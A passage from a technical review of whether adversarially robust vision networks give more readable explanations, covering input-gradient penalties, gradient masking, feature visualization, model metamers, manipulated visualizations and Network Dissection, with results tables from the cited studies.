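They scored the maps against boxes around the objects. The table gives two of their measures, the share of the attribution that falls inside the box and the share of the attributions inside the box that are positive:

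| Map | Share inside box, standard | Share inside box, robust | Positive share, standard | Positive share, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gradient at the boundary | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Boundary-based Integrated Gradients | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Boundary-based Integrated Gradients did best on the robust network. On the standard one, its share inside the box was about the same as SmoothGrad's 0.55. Wang and colleagues suggest that the boundary-based method's high positive share may come partly from the choice of starting point. They also admit that the boxes are an imperfect reference, since some miss relevant objects and others include too much background.

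The second row is evidence against the claim in their title. On the standard network, moving the measurement to the boundary gave the true normal, or something close to it, but the map was no better at finding the object. Wang and colleagues reply that a good map has to combine several pieces of the boundary. But adversarial training raised the share inside the box from 0.47 to 0.60 for the same single gradient, so most of the improvement must come from a change in the boundary itself. The standard network's boundary faces in directions that look like noise to people, so a faithful map of it will look like noise too.

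## Can penalizing input gradients give robustness and readable explanations together?

Adversarial training moves the decision boundary at considerable cost. Since a small attack acts much like a penalty on the input gradient, a cheaper alternative is to leave the images alone and add the penalty to the loss. Drucker and LeCun introduced this method in 1992 under the name double backpropagation, to help networks generalize to new data. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested it as a defence and looked at whether it also made the gradients easier to read. Their loss is

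$$L_{\text{total}} = L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda\,\lVert \nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\rVert_2^2$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. One training step goes as follows:

1. Run the network on a batch of unaltered images and compute the loss.
2. Backpropagate to the pixels to get the input gradient, and keep a record of this calculation.
3. Square the gradient values, add them up, multiply by λ and add the result to the loss.
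4. Backpropagate this total to the weights. The calculation goes back through step 2 as well as step 1, so it takes derivatives of derivatives.
5. Update the weights.

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, counted five passes through the network per batch for training with the gradient penalty, compared with two for standard training and eight for adversarial training with three PGD steps. The measured times were in about the same proportion, at 1.85, 0.75 and 2.94 seconds respectively. The penalty would need about a third of the computation used in the seven-step adversarial training of the reference ResNet-50.

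### Early results on digits and letters

Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces. They compared the penalty with standard training, single-step adversarial training, and defensive distillation, which trains a network a second time on its own softened class probabilities.

The penalty worked best against transferred attacks, in which the attacker alters an image to fool one network and then shows it to another. Adversarial training sometimes did slightly better up to a perturbation size of 0.3, the size used in training, but the penalized networks were generally more accurate beyond it. The penalized networks did much less well against white-box attacks, which use the target network's own gradients, and Ross and Doshi-Velez concede that they "seem vulnerable" to these. They also chose λ by accuracy under transferred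 attacks, which favours the penalty on the test where it did best.

They judged the readability of the gradients by eye. The penalized networks' gradients looked smoother and made more sense as explanations than those of the other networks, including the adversarially trained ones. But the adversarial training used only the single-step attack and mixed in clean images, so the comparison gives little evidence about networks trained with PGD.

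Eleven people judged how readable the adversarial examples were. An attack follows the gradient, so if the gradient makes sense, following it should turn one digit into something that looks like another. Each person saw 30 altered digits and named the two most plausible labels for each. The table shows how often they thought the attacker's target was the best label, and how often the network's mistake was reasonable, meaning that the person found the target plausible or couldn't recognize any digit.

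| Training | MNIST, target was best label | MNIST, mistake reasonable | SVHN, target was best label | SVHN, mistake reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.0% | 26.0% | 40.0% | 63.3% |
| Distillation | 0.0% | 23.5% | 1.7% | 25.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 16.4% | 41.8% | 46.3% | 81.5% |

This supports the idea that the penalized networks respond to changes that people can see, but the evidence is weak. The penalized and standard networks differed in how often their mistakes seemed unreasonable, but the p-values were 0.07 and 0.08, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. The study also counted mistakes on unrecognizable images as reasonable, which favours any network that forces the attacker to damage the image more. It didn't include adversarially trained networks, so it can't show which method makes attacks more readable.

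### Penalizing only the irrelevant pixels

The penalty treats all pixels alike, although a user may know that some of them shouldn't matter. A few months earlier, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, had used this knowledge in a more selective penalty. They gave each image a mask A, with a 1 for every pixel that should be irrelevant and a 0 elsewhere, and added this term to the loss:

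$$\lambda \sum_d \Big( A_d\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_d} \sum_k \log p_k(x) \Big)^2$$

Here p_k is the predicted probability of class k. The term shrinks gradients on irrelevant pixels but doesn't enlarge them on relevant ones, because even an important pixel can have a small gradient when the image is far from the decision boundary. If the mask covers the whole image, the method becomes a form of double backpropagation.

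Researchers tested an input-gradient penalty by adding a small grey square to a random corner of each MNIST image. In the training images, the shade of the square revealed the digit, while in the test images it was random. A small network trained normally reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images but only 55% on the test images, compared with 96% when the same architecture was trained and tested on ordinary MNIST. Its gradients highlighted the square. When the penalty was applied to the gradients at the square's pixels, test accuracy returned to the ordinary MNIST level, so the network must have largely stopped using the square. If the penalty had only flattened the gradient around each training image, the network could still have used the shades to tell digits apart, because they differed by at least 25 brightness levels from one digit to the next, and the random shades in the test images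 would have misled it.

This penalty changes the network to make a given explanation true, but someone has to know about the misleading cue first. When nobody does, Ross and colleagues suggest training a series of networks, penalizing each one wherever the earlier networks' gradients were largest. On the images with grey squares, the second network recovered the ordinary accuracy, although some later ones began to use the squares again. A person then has to choose a network based on the explanations.

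### Gradient masking

A small gradient doesn't always mean that a network is hard to fool. Take a classifier with two classes and let s be the score of the correct class minus the score of the other. The decision changes when s crosses zero. If p is the probability given to the correct class, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p)\,\nabla_x s$$

At s = 2, p is about 0.88, so the factor 1 − p is 0.12. Multiplying all the network's scores by 10 raises the difference s to 20 and reduces 1 − p to about two billionths. The gradient of the loss becomes nearly six million times smaller, even though ∇s is ten times as large. But the boundary hasn't moved, and every altered image that fooled the old network also fools the new one. An attacker who follows the gradient may fail to find these images, because the computer rounds such small numbers to zero.

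This is gradient masking, and in principle a network could satisfy a penalty on the loss gradient in the same way. Gradient masking occurred in the distilled networks that Ross and Doshi-Velez tested on MNIST and notMNIST. These networks appeared robust because their gradients vanished so completely that the sign attack usually returned the original image, but images altered with another network's gradients fooled them easily.

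Gradient masking was common in early research. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on masking or similar effects. According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), a typical sign of masking is that attacks without access to the network's gradients succeed where white-box attacks fail. The networks that Ross and Doshi-Velez trained with the gradient penalty showed the opposite pattern, so masking probably doesn't explain their resistance to transferred attacks. But the accuracy figures came from single-step attacks, which are weaker than PGD.

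Researchers now often use AutoAttack, which combines white-box attacks on several losses with an attack that uses no gradients. A network that masks the gradient of one loss is therefore much less likely to appear robust.

### The penalty on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues applied the penalty to a Swin Transformer, a type of vision transformer, on the full ImageNet dataset. They penalized the L1 norm of the gradient instead of the squared L2 norm, which matches an L∞ attack. Both robust networks started from a network already trained on clean images, and neither lost much more clean accuracy than the other. The last three columns show accuracy under AutoAttack:

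| Training | Clean accuracy | Budget 1/255 | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial, three-step PGD | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

At a perturbation budget of 4/255, penalizing input gradients gave 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, without training on any attacked images. The gap is smaller at lower budgets, though adversarial training aimed at those budgets might have done better.

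Several checks make masking an unlikely explanation. Accuracy fell smoothly to zero as the attack budget grew. Doubling the number of steps in most of AutoAttack's components raised its success rate by only 0.02 points. The penalized network had 63.59% accuracy on images altered to fool the adversarially trained network, but 54% under a PGD attack that used its own gradients. White-box attacks were therefore stronger than transferred ones, as expected without masking.

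The remaining gap probably arises because the penalty acts only at the training image. Adversarial training acts at the attacked image, so it also controls the network's behavior some distance from the original. The two robust networks had gradients of similar size on clean images, but the penalized network's gradients grew faster as Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved the images in the direction of an attack.

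Earlier researchers had found the penalty much weaker than adversarial training on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trace this to the activation function, the simple nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. They took a ResNet-50 with ReLU units and replaced these with GeLU or SiLU, which have similar shapes but no sharp corner. After a brief period of retraining, they trained each version with both methods:

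| Activation | Clean, penalty | AutoAttack, penalty | Clean, adversarial | AutoAttack, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

The slope of a ReLU is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so the input gradient depends on which units are switched on. A tiny change in the weights usually switches no unit on or off, so differentiating the input gradient with respect to the weights gives no information about which units to switch. With GeLU or SiLU, the slope changes gradually and training can adjust it. Adversarial training needs only ordinary derivatives of the loss, so the ReLU's sharp corner at zero has little effect on it. The penalty also required an adaptive optimizer and a low initial learning rate. Without them, training could collapse even with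 smooth activations.

To measure readability, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared each saliency map with the edges in the photograph. The correlation was −0.45 for the standard network and 0.56 for both the penalized and adversarially trained networks. The standard network's gradients were largest in flat areas, while both robust networks' gradients followed outlines. On this measure, the penalty makes maps just as readable as adversarial training does, with less than two thirds of the compute. But an edge detector that doesn't use the network at all would get a perfect score, so the measure can't show whether the maps are faithful to the network.

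### Training for edge-shaped gradients

If readable gradients themselves make a network robust, training a network to have them should make it robust even without limiting the gradients' size. Ganz and colleagues found some support for this on small images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested it on ImageNet by training the Swin Transformer so that the gradient of a likely class's score pointed in the same direction as a map of the image's edges. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 rose from zero to 35.02%, and its accuracy on clean images was 76.80%.

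They conclude that the resemblance directly causes robustness. But the edge map was the same whichever class the training step selected, which allows another explanation. The network's decision depends only on the differences between class scores, so if an attack changes the scores of all the likely classes in the same way, much of its effect cancels out. Such a network could be robust because its classes share a gradient direction, whatever that direction looks like. Its maps would also be poor explanations, because they couldn't show why the network chose one class over another.

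In one version of the experiment, training matched the edges with the absolute values of the gradient, which saliency maps usually display. The maps came to resemble edges, but the network did not become robust. The gradient kept changing sign from one pixel to the next, and taking absolute values hid this. A saliency map can therefore look right to a person while the network remains easy to fool.

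### Copying the maps of a robust network

In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) used a robust network's saliency maps as training targets for a second network. They first trained a network adversarially against L2 attacks, computed its SmoothGrad map for each training image, and set the weakest values to zero. They then trained a new network on clean images with a loss that encouraged its gradient for the correct class to point in the same direction as the target map and penalized the gradient's size.

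To find out whether the content of the maps mattered, they also tried maps with their pixels shuffled, maps from a standard network, and a penalty on the gradients of all class scores with no target at all. These are the results for wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, where the robust network that supplied the maps had an L2 training budget of 80/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | L2 attack, 80/255 | L∞ attack, 4/255 | L∞ attack, 8/255 |
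|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.00% | 11.84% | 0.74% | 0.01% |
| Adversarial | 90.34% | 75.14% | 59.43% | 25.37% |
| Gradient penalty, no target | 85.41% | 58.96% | 32.27% | 2.51% |
| Robust network's SmoothGrad, shuffled | 85.70% | 58.20% | 29.19% | 1.87% |
| Standard network's SmoothGrad | 84.39% | 53.84% | 28.00% | 1.84% |
| Robust network's plain gradient | 85.39% | 62.45% | 39.93% | 8.20% |
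| Robust network's SmoothGrad | 85.69% | 63.71% | 46.64% | 14.25% |

Most of the resistance to the weakest attack comes from keeping the gradient small, since even shuffled maps gave 58%. The robust network's maps gave a clear advantage against the stronger attacks. On MNIST, Noack and colleagues shuffled between 10% and 100% of the pixels and found that robustness fell as they shuffled more, even though the gradients also became smaller. So the gradient's direction matters as well as its size.

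It's harder to say that readability is what matters. The useful targets all came from an adversarially trained network and may have passed on its robustness, whether or not a person could read them. Noack and colleagues reply that SmoothGrad maps are more readable than plain gradients from the same network and also worked better. But SmoothGrad's averaging also captures how the robust network behaves near the image, which could help by itself. When the network that supplied the maps had a larger training budget of 320/255, SmoothGrad had only a small advantage over plain gradients under L∞ attacks and did slightly worse under L2 attacks.

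The copied robustness also failed under strong attacks. At an L2 budget of 320/255, the best networks trained on the maps kept about 12.5% accuracy, compared with 58.29% for the adversarially trained network. Under the strongest attack on MNIST, the networks trained on the maps scored slightly higher than the adversarially trained one, 11.5% against 10.9%, but both were close to the 10% expected from guessing. All these figures come from 40-step PGD, and a stronger test such as AutoAttack might lower them. Noack and colleagues don't propose the method as a practical defence, since it requires an adversarially trained network to begin with.

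### Keeping the maps stable

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, trained for maps that stay the same under attack. Their argument applies to any map whose values add up to the class score, as a class activation map's do after rescaling. Suppose a network gives a photograph a score of 8 for panda and 2 for gibbon. To change the answer to gibbon, an attacker has to close a gap of 6 by lowering one score, raising the other, or both. Since each map adds up to its score, the changes in the two maps must also total at least 6. In general, if I(x, y) is the map for the correct class y and y′ is the attacker's target, every successful attack satisfies

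$$\tfrac12\Big(\lVert I(x,y)-I(x',y)\rVert_1+\lVert I(x,y')-I(x',y')\rVert_1\Big)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\big(f_y(x)-f_{y'}(x)\big)$$

where x′ is the altered image and f gives the class scores. If no allowed change to the image can move the maps this much, no attack can succeed. The argument doesn't require the maps to be readable, though. Shuffling the pixels of all the maps in the same way would make them meaningless to a person and leave both sides of the inequality unchanged.

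The training method searches for the change to each image that disturbs the maps most, then penalizes the disturbance. A variant searches for the change that most increases the classification loss. Both compute the classification loss term in training only on clean images, but searching for altered images still requires attacks and most of the computation they involve.

On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, the two versions kept 27.0% and 29.0% accuracy under 200-step PGD, compared with 17.0% for ordinary adversarial training. Stabilizing only the correct class's map gave 6.5%, as expected from the theory, because an attacker can still raise another class's score.

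The advantage over adversarial training is less certain. The test used only 200 images, so each figure has a margin of error of five or six points. The network was also very narrow, and the 17.0% from adversarial training is a weak baseline. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), Mądry and colleagues' network kept at least 44% accuracy under each of several stronger attacks at the same budget. On another small network, Boopathy and colleagues found that adversarial training did better than the first version of their method, 28.5% to 21.5%.

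They checked for gradient masking by confirming that accuracy fell with larger budgets and more attack steps. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that a network can pass all five of the usual checks even when its apparent robustness comes from masking. An attack that uses no gradients would be a better test.

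## Are feature visualizations and inverted representations more recognizable?

Feature visualization and representation inversion change the image by following the input gradient for hundreds or thousands of steps, whereas a saliency map leaves the image unchanged. Any noise in the gradient builds up over those steps, so these two methods depend much more on clean gradients than saliency maps do.

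### The two optimization problems

With R(x) again standing for a layer's activations, inversion moves a source image x₁ towards the representation of a target x₂. Feature visualization instead looks for the change δ to a starting image x₀ that most raises the activation of one unit i:

$$\max_\delta \; R(x_0+\delta)_i$$

A linear layer shows why the result can look like noise. Let R(x) = Wx, where each row wᵢ of the matrix W holds one unit's weights. If the change may have an L2 size of at most r, the best visualization is x₀ + r wᵢ/‖wᵢ‖, which is the starting image plus a copy of the unit's gradient. Gradient descent on the inversion problem ends at

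$$x_1 + P\,(x_2-x_1)$$

where P keeps the part of the difference between the two images that can be built from the rows of W, and drops the rest.

The second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 values, while a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. If the 2,048 rows were random static, P would keep only about √(2,048/150,528), or 12%, of the length of the difference between the source and the target. The result would have exactly the target's representation but look like the source with faint static on top. If the rows were instead the broad patterns in which photographs differ most, the same number of rows could carry over most of what a person sees in the target.

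The regularizers that practitioners add against this static, also called priors, take several forms. The simplest is jitter. The program shifts, rotates or rescales the picture slightly before each step, so a pattern survives only if it still works after being moved. Another penalizes high frequencies through the total variation, the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$R_{TV}(x)=\sum_{i,j}\big[(x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2+(x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\big]$$

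A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels is high for a fine checkerboard, where every pair of neighbours differs, and low for a picture that is half black and half white, where pixels differ only along one line. The strongest priors are learned by a generative network, which generates the picture. The optimizer can adjust only that network's input, so the picture looks fairly natural whatever the classifier has learned.

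### Results without priors

Engstrom and colleagues used none of these. For inversion, they started with a randomly chosen source photograph and took up to 10,000 gradient steps to bring its representation closer to that of a target photograph. With the standard ResNet-50, the result often still looked like the source, much as in the linear example. With the robust ResNet-50, the result resembled the target for every source they show, though it was not an exact copy.

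The robust network in the main experiments had learned only nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects. But inversion, starting from noise, also recovered photographs from other ImageNet classes, and even artificial patterns. The layer must therefore keep a good deal of visual information that isn't needed for classification.

Inversion also makes it possible to blend two images. For a number λ between 0 and 1, they mixed the two representations and searched for an image to match the mixture:

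$$x_\lambda=\arg\min_x \lVert \lambda R(x_1)+(1-\lambda)R(x_2)-R(x)\rVert_2$$

Averaging the pixels of two photographs produces an image with both faintly overlaid. The robust network produced plausible in-between images. The standard network's results looked much like the pixel average, where the search had started.

On the standard network, 200 steps of feature visualization mostly produced meaningless patterns or something close to the starting image. On the robust network, visualizing a given unit produced the same recognizable concept whether the starting image was a photograph or noise. Stopping early added the concept to the starting photograph, such as stripes on an animal. Engstrom and colleagues also tried jitter and rotation on a standard VGG16, the architecture they thought gave the best visualizations among standard networks. The images improved but were still much harder to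 recognize than the robust network's.

Nearly all of this evidence consists of displayed pictures, though the images and units were often chosen at random. The exception is that Engstrom and colleagues limited how much they could change the source image and measured how close its representation could get to the target's. They got a close match under a small limit with the standard network, but with the robust network they needed a limit far larger than its training budget of 3.

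That result deserves more weight than the pictures. The layer has so few values that a huge number of images share almost any representation, and a recognizable inversion is only one of them. Limiting the distance is a way to look for images that match the representation but still show something else. A failed search doesn't prove that no such image exists, but this one covered the kind that was easiest to find for the standard network.

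### Pictures of whole classes

Raising a class score instead of a single activation gives a picture of what the network has learned about a class. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used this to generate images:

$$x=\arg\min_{\lVert x'-x_0\rVert_2\le\varepsilon} L(x',y),\qquad x_0\sim\mathcal N(\mu_y,\Sigma_y)$$

The starting image x₀ is a random draw from a normal distribution fitted to real photographs of class y. It is blurry but has roughly the right colours and layout, so it acts as a mild prior, and the classifier adds the rest. The resulting images showed recognizable animals and objects, even though the robust ImageNet classifier used was only 45% accurate.

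Santurkar and colleagues scored their robust classifier's ImageNet pictures on two metrics, which disagreed about whether they were better than those of BigGAN, then the leading image generator. The Inception Score is high when a separate classifier confidently assigns generated images to a wide range of classes. The robust classifier's pictures scored 259 and BigGAN's scored 233. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the internal features of generated and real images, and lower is better. BigGAN scored 7.4 and the robust classifier 36.0. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their pictures are in effect adversarial examples, which often transfer to other classifiers and so would raise the Inception Score whether or not people find them convincing.

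The same procedure sharpened photographs that had been reduced to one eighth of their resolution in each direction. The output looked much crisper than ordinary interpolation, especially around the object. But its peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures closeness to the true pixels, was only 21.53 decibels, compared with 21.30 for interpolation. That is about 5% less squared error, so most of the added sharpness came from plausible detail rather than detail recovered from the original.

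Santurkar and colleagues trained classifiers to tell horses from zebras and used them to turn images of one animal into the other. This worked with an L2-trained classifier, but they ran into trouble with L∞-trained ones. They attributed the trouble to the task being so easy that a classifier can rely on backgrounds instead of the animals. For interpretability, this failure is more interesting than the successes because it could alert an engineer checking the classifier to that reliance.

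Boychev (2023), in *Interpretable Computer Vision Models through Adversarial Training*, put numbers on the difference between standard and robust networks. He trained one pair of ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and one pair of ResNet-50s on 150 ImageNet classes, using L2 budgets of 0.5 and 1.5. He generated 9,000 or 10,000 class pictures per network, and also compared inverted images with their targets in the feature space of a separate network, InceptionV3. Lower is better in every column:

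| Dataset and training | FID of class pictures | Distance to target, first set | Distance to target, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 152.29 | 30.1 | 30.07 |
| CIFAR-10, robust | 88.25 | 20.05 | 21.18 |
| 150 ImageNet classes, standard | 237.53 | 23.3 | 26.75 |
| 150 ImageNet classes, robust | 81.2 | 12.84 | 14.91 |

Both networks in a pair started from the same kind of blurred image, so the starting image can't explain the gap. Still, real photographs score 5.39 and 7.62 on FID, and the robust networks' pictures score much worse. The inversion distances cover only the small sets of images that Boychev displays, and there was only one pair of networks per dataset. The standard networks were also visualized without jitter or any other prior, although people normally use one.

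*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) later used a robust classifier's gradients to steer a diffusion model, and got better images than with an ordinary classifier's gradients. Better images are little evidence that the robust classifier is easier to understand.

### What people recognize

Someone who sees an inverted image beside its target knows what to look for. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, showed people inverted images without their targets. To make each image, they started from noise and changed it until the activations it produced at one stage of a network nearly matched those of a photograph. They call the result a model metamer, after the term for physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart. They did this for several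 stages of each network, from early to late, and discarded any image whose match was no better than chance or that the network put in a different category from the photograph.

Participants saw each picture for 0.3 seconds, followed by a noise pattern, and chose one of 16 categories such as dog, chair or airplane. Random guessing would be right 6% of the time. On ordinary photographs, people in an earlier laboratory version of the experiment were right 89% of the time, and the online participants did at least as well.

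Pictures matched at the early stages of standard networks were easy for people to recognize, because these stages keep nearly everything in the image. Recognition fell from stage to stage until it was close to guessing at the last ones. This happened in all ten standard networks in the main tests, including five trained on larger datasets. People's wrong answers at the late stages showed no consistent pattern, so the pictures didn't suggest a particular wrong object. The networks classified the same pictures about as well as the original photographs.

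Even when a metamer is unrecognizable, its activations match the photograph's, so the tool has correctly shown that the network treats the two images alike from that stage on. Here the standard network's pictures are as faithful as the robust network's, but the two sets differ in how much a person can recognize in them.

Adversarial training made the pictures more recognizable in every ResNet-50 and AlexNet that Feather and colleagues tested, with 20 participants for each architecture. The effect was very large, with a partial eta squared above 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on random changes of the same size did not have this benefit. But people still recognized pictures from the late stages of every robust network less often than photographs. Asking people to choose among 16 categories also overstates how recognizable the pictures are, since people may be able to rule out most of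 the options even when an image is badly distorted. The second-to-last layer of a robust network is therefore less invertible than Engstrom and colleagues' figures suggest.

Adversarial training doesn't guarantee recognizable metamers. It teaches a network to ignore small changes that people ignore, but metamers test whether people also ignore what the network ignores. A network that gave the same output for every image would be impossible to attack, and all its metamers would be noise. Robustness alone doesn't stop a network from ignoring differences that people notice. Only the need to classify correctly limits this.

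The most robust network doesn't necessarily produce the most recognizable metamers. Across 26 visual networks, robustness and metamer recognizability had a rank correlation of 0.73, mostly because adversarially trained networks scored higher on both than the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two AlexNets modified to be more robust without adversarial training were about equally hard to attack, but people recognized one network's metamers much more often than the other's. The one with more recognizable metamers blurred its feature maps before shrinking them, while the other had a first stage modelled on the visual cortex.

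In networks that recognize spoken words, adversarial training also usually made the matched sounds easier for people to identify, although one network trained against attacks on the raw waveform showed no significant gain. Training against attacks on a later stage, which imitates the inner ear's frequency analysis, worked better.

Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. The other networks mostly failed to recognize metamers from the late stages of a standard ResNet-50 but did better on those from robust networks, and their success rates closely tracked people's. Much of what makes a standard network's metamers unrecognizable therefore seems to be specific to that network, and adversarial training removes some of it.

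### Priors on standard networks

A prior that penalizes static did not fully substitute for adversarial training when Feather and colleagues tested one on a standard AlexNet. They added the total variation penalty and a second penalty on extreme pixel values, a combination that Mahendran and Vedaldi had proposed in 2015. People recognized more of the pictures than without the penalties, but still clearly fewer than those from an adversarially trained AlexNet.

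The smoothing prior also tended to make the pictures match the photograph's activations less well. With the strongest smoothing, only 2 of 400 pictures passed the matching test at the first stage. The user of a standard network therefore has to give up some accuracy about what the network represents to get a picture that people can read, while a robust network's picture can be clearer and still match the activations.

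Much better priors now exist. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) treats an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). The method fixes the magnitudes to keep the picture close to natural images and optimizes only the phases. This prevents most static, which requires unusually strong high-frequency waves. The network still controls most of the content, because the phases determine where edges and shapes appear. The method produced better images than earlier methods and worked on large modern networks, without a learned model of images.

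This may well close much of the visible gap. It would not make the standard network's representation any more like a person's, because the static that the method excludes would still activate the unit. A user who sees only the clean picture could wrongly conclude that the unit needs what the picture shows. It would be worth running Feather and colleagues' recognition test on standard networks with this newer prior and recording how well the activations match.

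In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) found that they could also get clearer pictures from standard networks by matching one picture to several networks at once, taking ten steps on each in turn. A group of four standard convolutional networks gave recognizable pictures even at 80% of their depth, where single networks did not. This fits the finding that the unreadable part is specific to each network. But the other networks serve as a prior, so the picture shows what the group has in common, which is of limited use for checking one particular model.

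The scores came from classifiers and image-quality measures, not from people. Groups of robust vision transformers produced natural-looking pictures that scored low on recognizability, so a picture can look natural without showing the right thing.

### Recognizable pictures that mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, ask whether a visualization describes the unit at all. They first showed that someone who can edit a network can make its visualizations show anything. Take a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to donuts. Add a small detector E that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic pictures, and wire up a new unit A with a large constant k:

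$$B=\mathrm{ReLU}(D-kE),\quad C=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(F-k(1-E)\big),\quad A=B+C$$

When the network processes a photograph, the unit's output matches that of a unit that detects feathers, so it responds to feathers. During visualization, its output matches that of a different unit, so the picture shows a donut. In another version, the visualization showed the Mona Lisa. Changing every unit in the last layer of an Inception-V1 to switch outputs like this lowered the network's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.15% to 68.74%.

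A second trick, which needs no detector, relies on the fact that visualizations usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues added components that stay inactive until the activation exceeds the highest level seen on photographs, and then take over. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 ended up with nearly the same visualization, and accuracy didn't change.

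Adversarial training does not prevent either trick. On a ResNet-50 trained with an L∞ budget of 4/255, the detector built for the standard Inception-V1 still distinguished visualizations from photographs 99.19% of the time. For the second trick, Geirhos and colleagues had to lower the threshold, because the robust network's activations on visualizations and photographs were closer together, and for some units a photograph even gave the higher activation. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 63.92% to 63.78%. The narrower gap is still a point in favour of robust models, since their visualizations push units less far beyond the activations that photographs produce.

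These tricks matter to an auditor who doesn't trust the developer, but a different test is more relevant for a network that nobody has manipulated. Geirhos and colleagues visualized ten classes in the last layer of an unmodified Inception-V1, ran the visualizations through the network, and compared the activations at every layer with those from photographs. In the first two thirds of the network, a visualization of a class was about as dissimilar to photographs of that class as photographs of other classes were. Similarity rose only in the last third. The network therefore classifies the visualizations correctly but processes them largely differently from photographs.

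They ran this test only on a standard network. The narrower gap in activations suggests that a robust network would do better. So does a check by Engstrom and colleagues, who found that the test photographs with the highest activations contained the concept in the visualization. But a visualization is most likely to be right when activations are high, and the check doesn't show what the unit does on the great majority of images.

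Geirhos and colleagues' theory concerns those images. Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 10, and a user has one picture that gives 10 and another that gives 0. A unit that gives nearly 10 for almost everything except the second picture would have the same two visualizations as a unit that gives nearly 0 for almost everything except the first. The user can't tell which unit they have, so their safest guess for any new image is 5, which they could have made without the pictures.

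The guess can improve if the activation is known to change slowly. If it changes by at most K per unit of L2 distance, then

$$f(x)\ge f_{\max}-K\,\lVert x-x_{\max}\rVert_2$$

so images close enough to the visualization must activate the unit strongly. Robust networks tend to change more slowly, which makes this the best theoretical reason to trust their visualizations more. The distances are discouraging, though. Two images of 224 by 224 pixels whose values differ by 0.3 on average are at least 116 apart. To guarantee an activation above 5 at that distance, the unit would have to need at least 232 units of distance to fall from 10 to 0, and a completely black image is only 388 away from a completely white one. Training with a budget of 3 guarantees nothing of the kind.

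This is a worst case, and trained networks may behave much better, since people who see visualizations predict some units' responses better than chance. Among 84 units of Inception-V1, Geirhos and colleagues found that people did better on those whose gradient changed direction less during the first steps of the optimization, with a rank correlation of −0.36. Robust networks often have steadier gradients, so more of their units might be easier to predict, but the correlation is weak and comes from one standard network.

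A more realistic visualization can even make it harder to notice that a unit responds to the background rather than the object. Geirhos and colleagues imagine training data in which every cow stands on grass, and a unit that responds only to the grass. A visualization of a lifelike cow in a meadow would pass their test, because photographs of cows activate the same units, but a viewer would conclude that the unit detects cows. A patch of green texture would look less impressive but show more accurately what the unit responds to.

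## Are individual units easier to understand?

Feature visualizations can mislead, so an engineer may want to check them. One way is to measure how well a unit's activity matches a concept across thousands of labelled images. Another is to show people what a unit responds to and ask them to predict its response to new images. Researchers have tried both on robust networks, and the results don't obviously agree.

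### How Network Dissection scores a unit

The images that Bau and colleagues collected for Network Dissection have labels for 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 object parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Most labels mark the exact pixels a concept covers, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole image.

The method marks the places where a unit's activation is in its top 0.5% and gives the unit the label of the best-matching concept, if the score exceeds 0.04. Because a unit's activation map is a coarse grid, the method enlarges it to the size of the image before marking the area. It adds up the intersections and unions over all the images before dividing:

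$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here M_k(x) is the area marked for unit k in image x, and L_c(x) is the area labelled as concept c. The sums include only images with at least one label from the same category as c, so the score for "striped" excludes photographs without texture labels.

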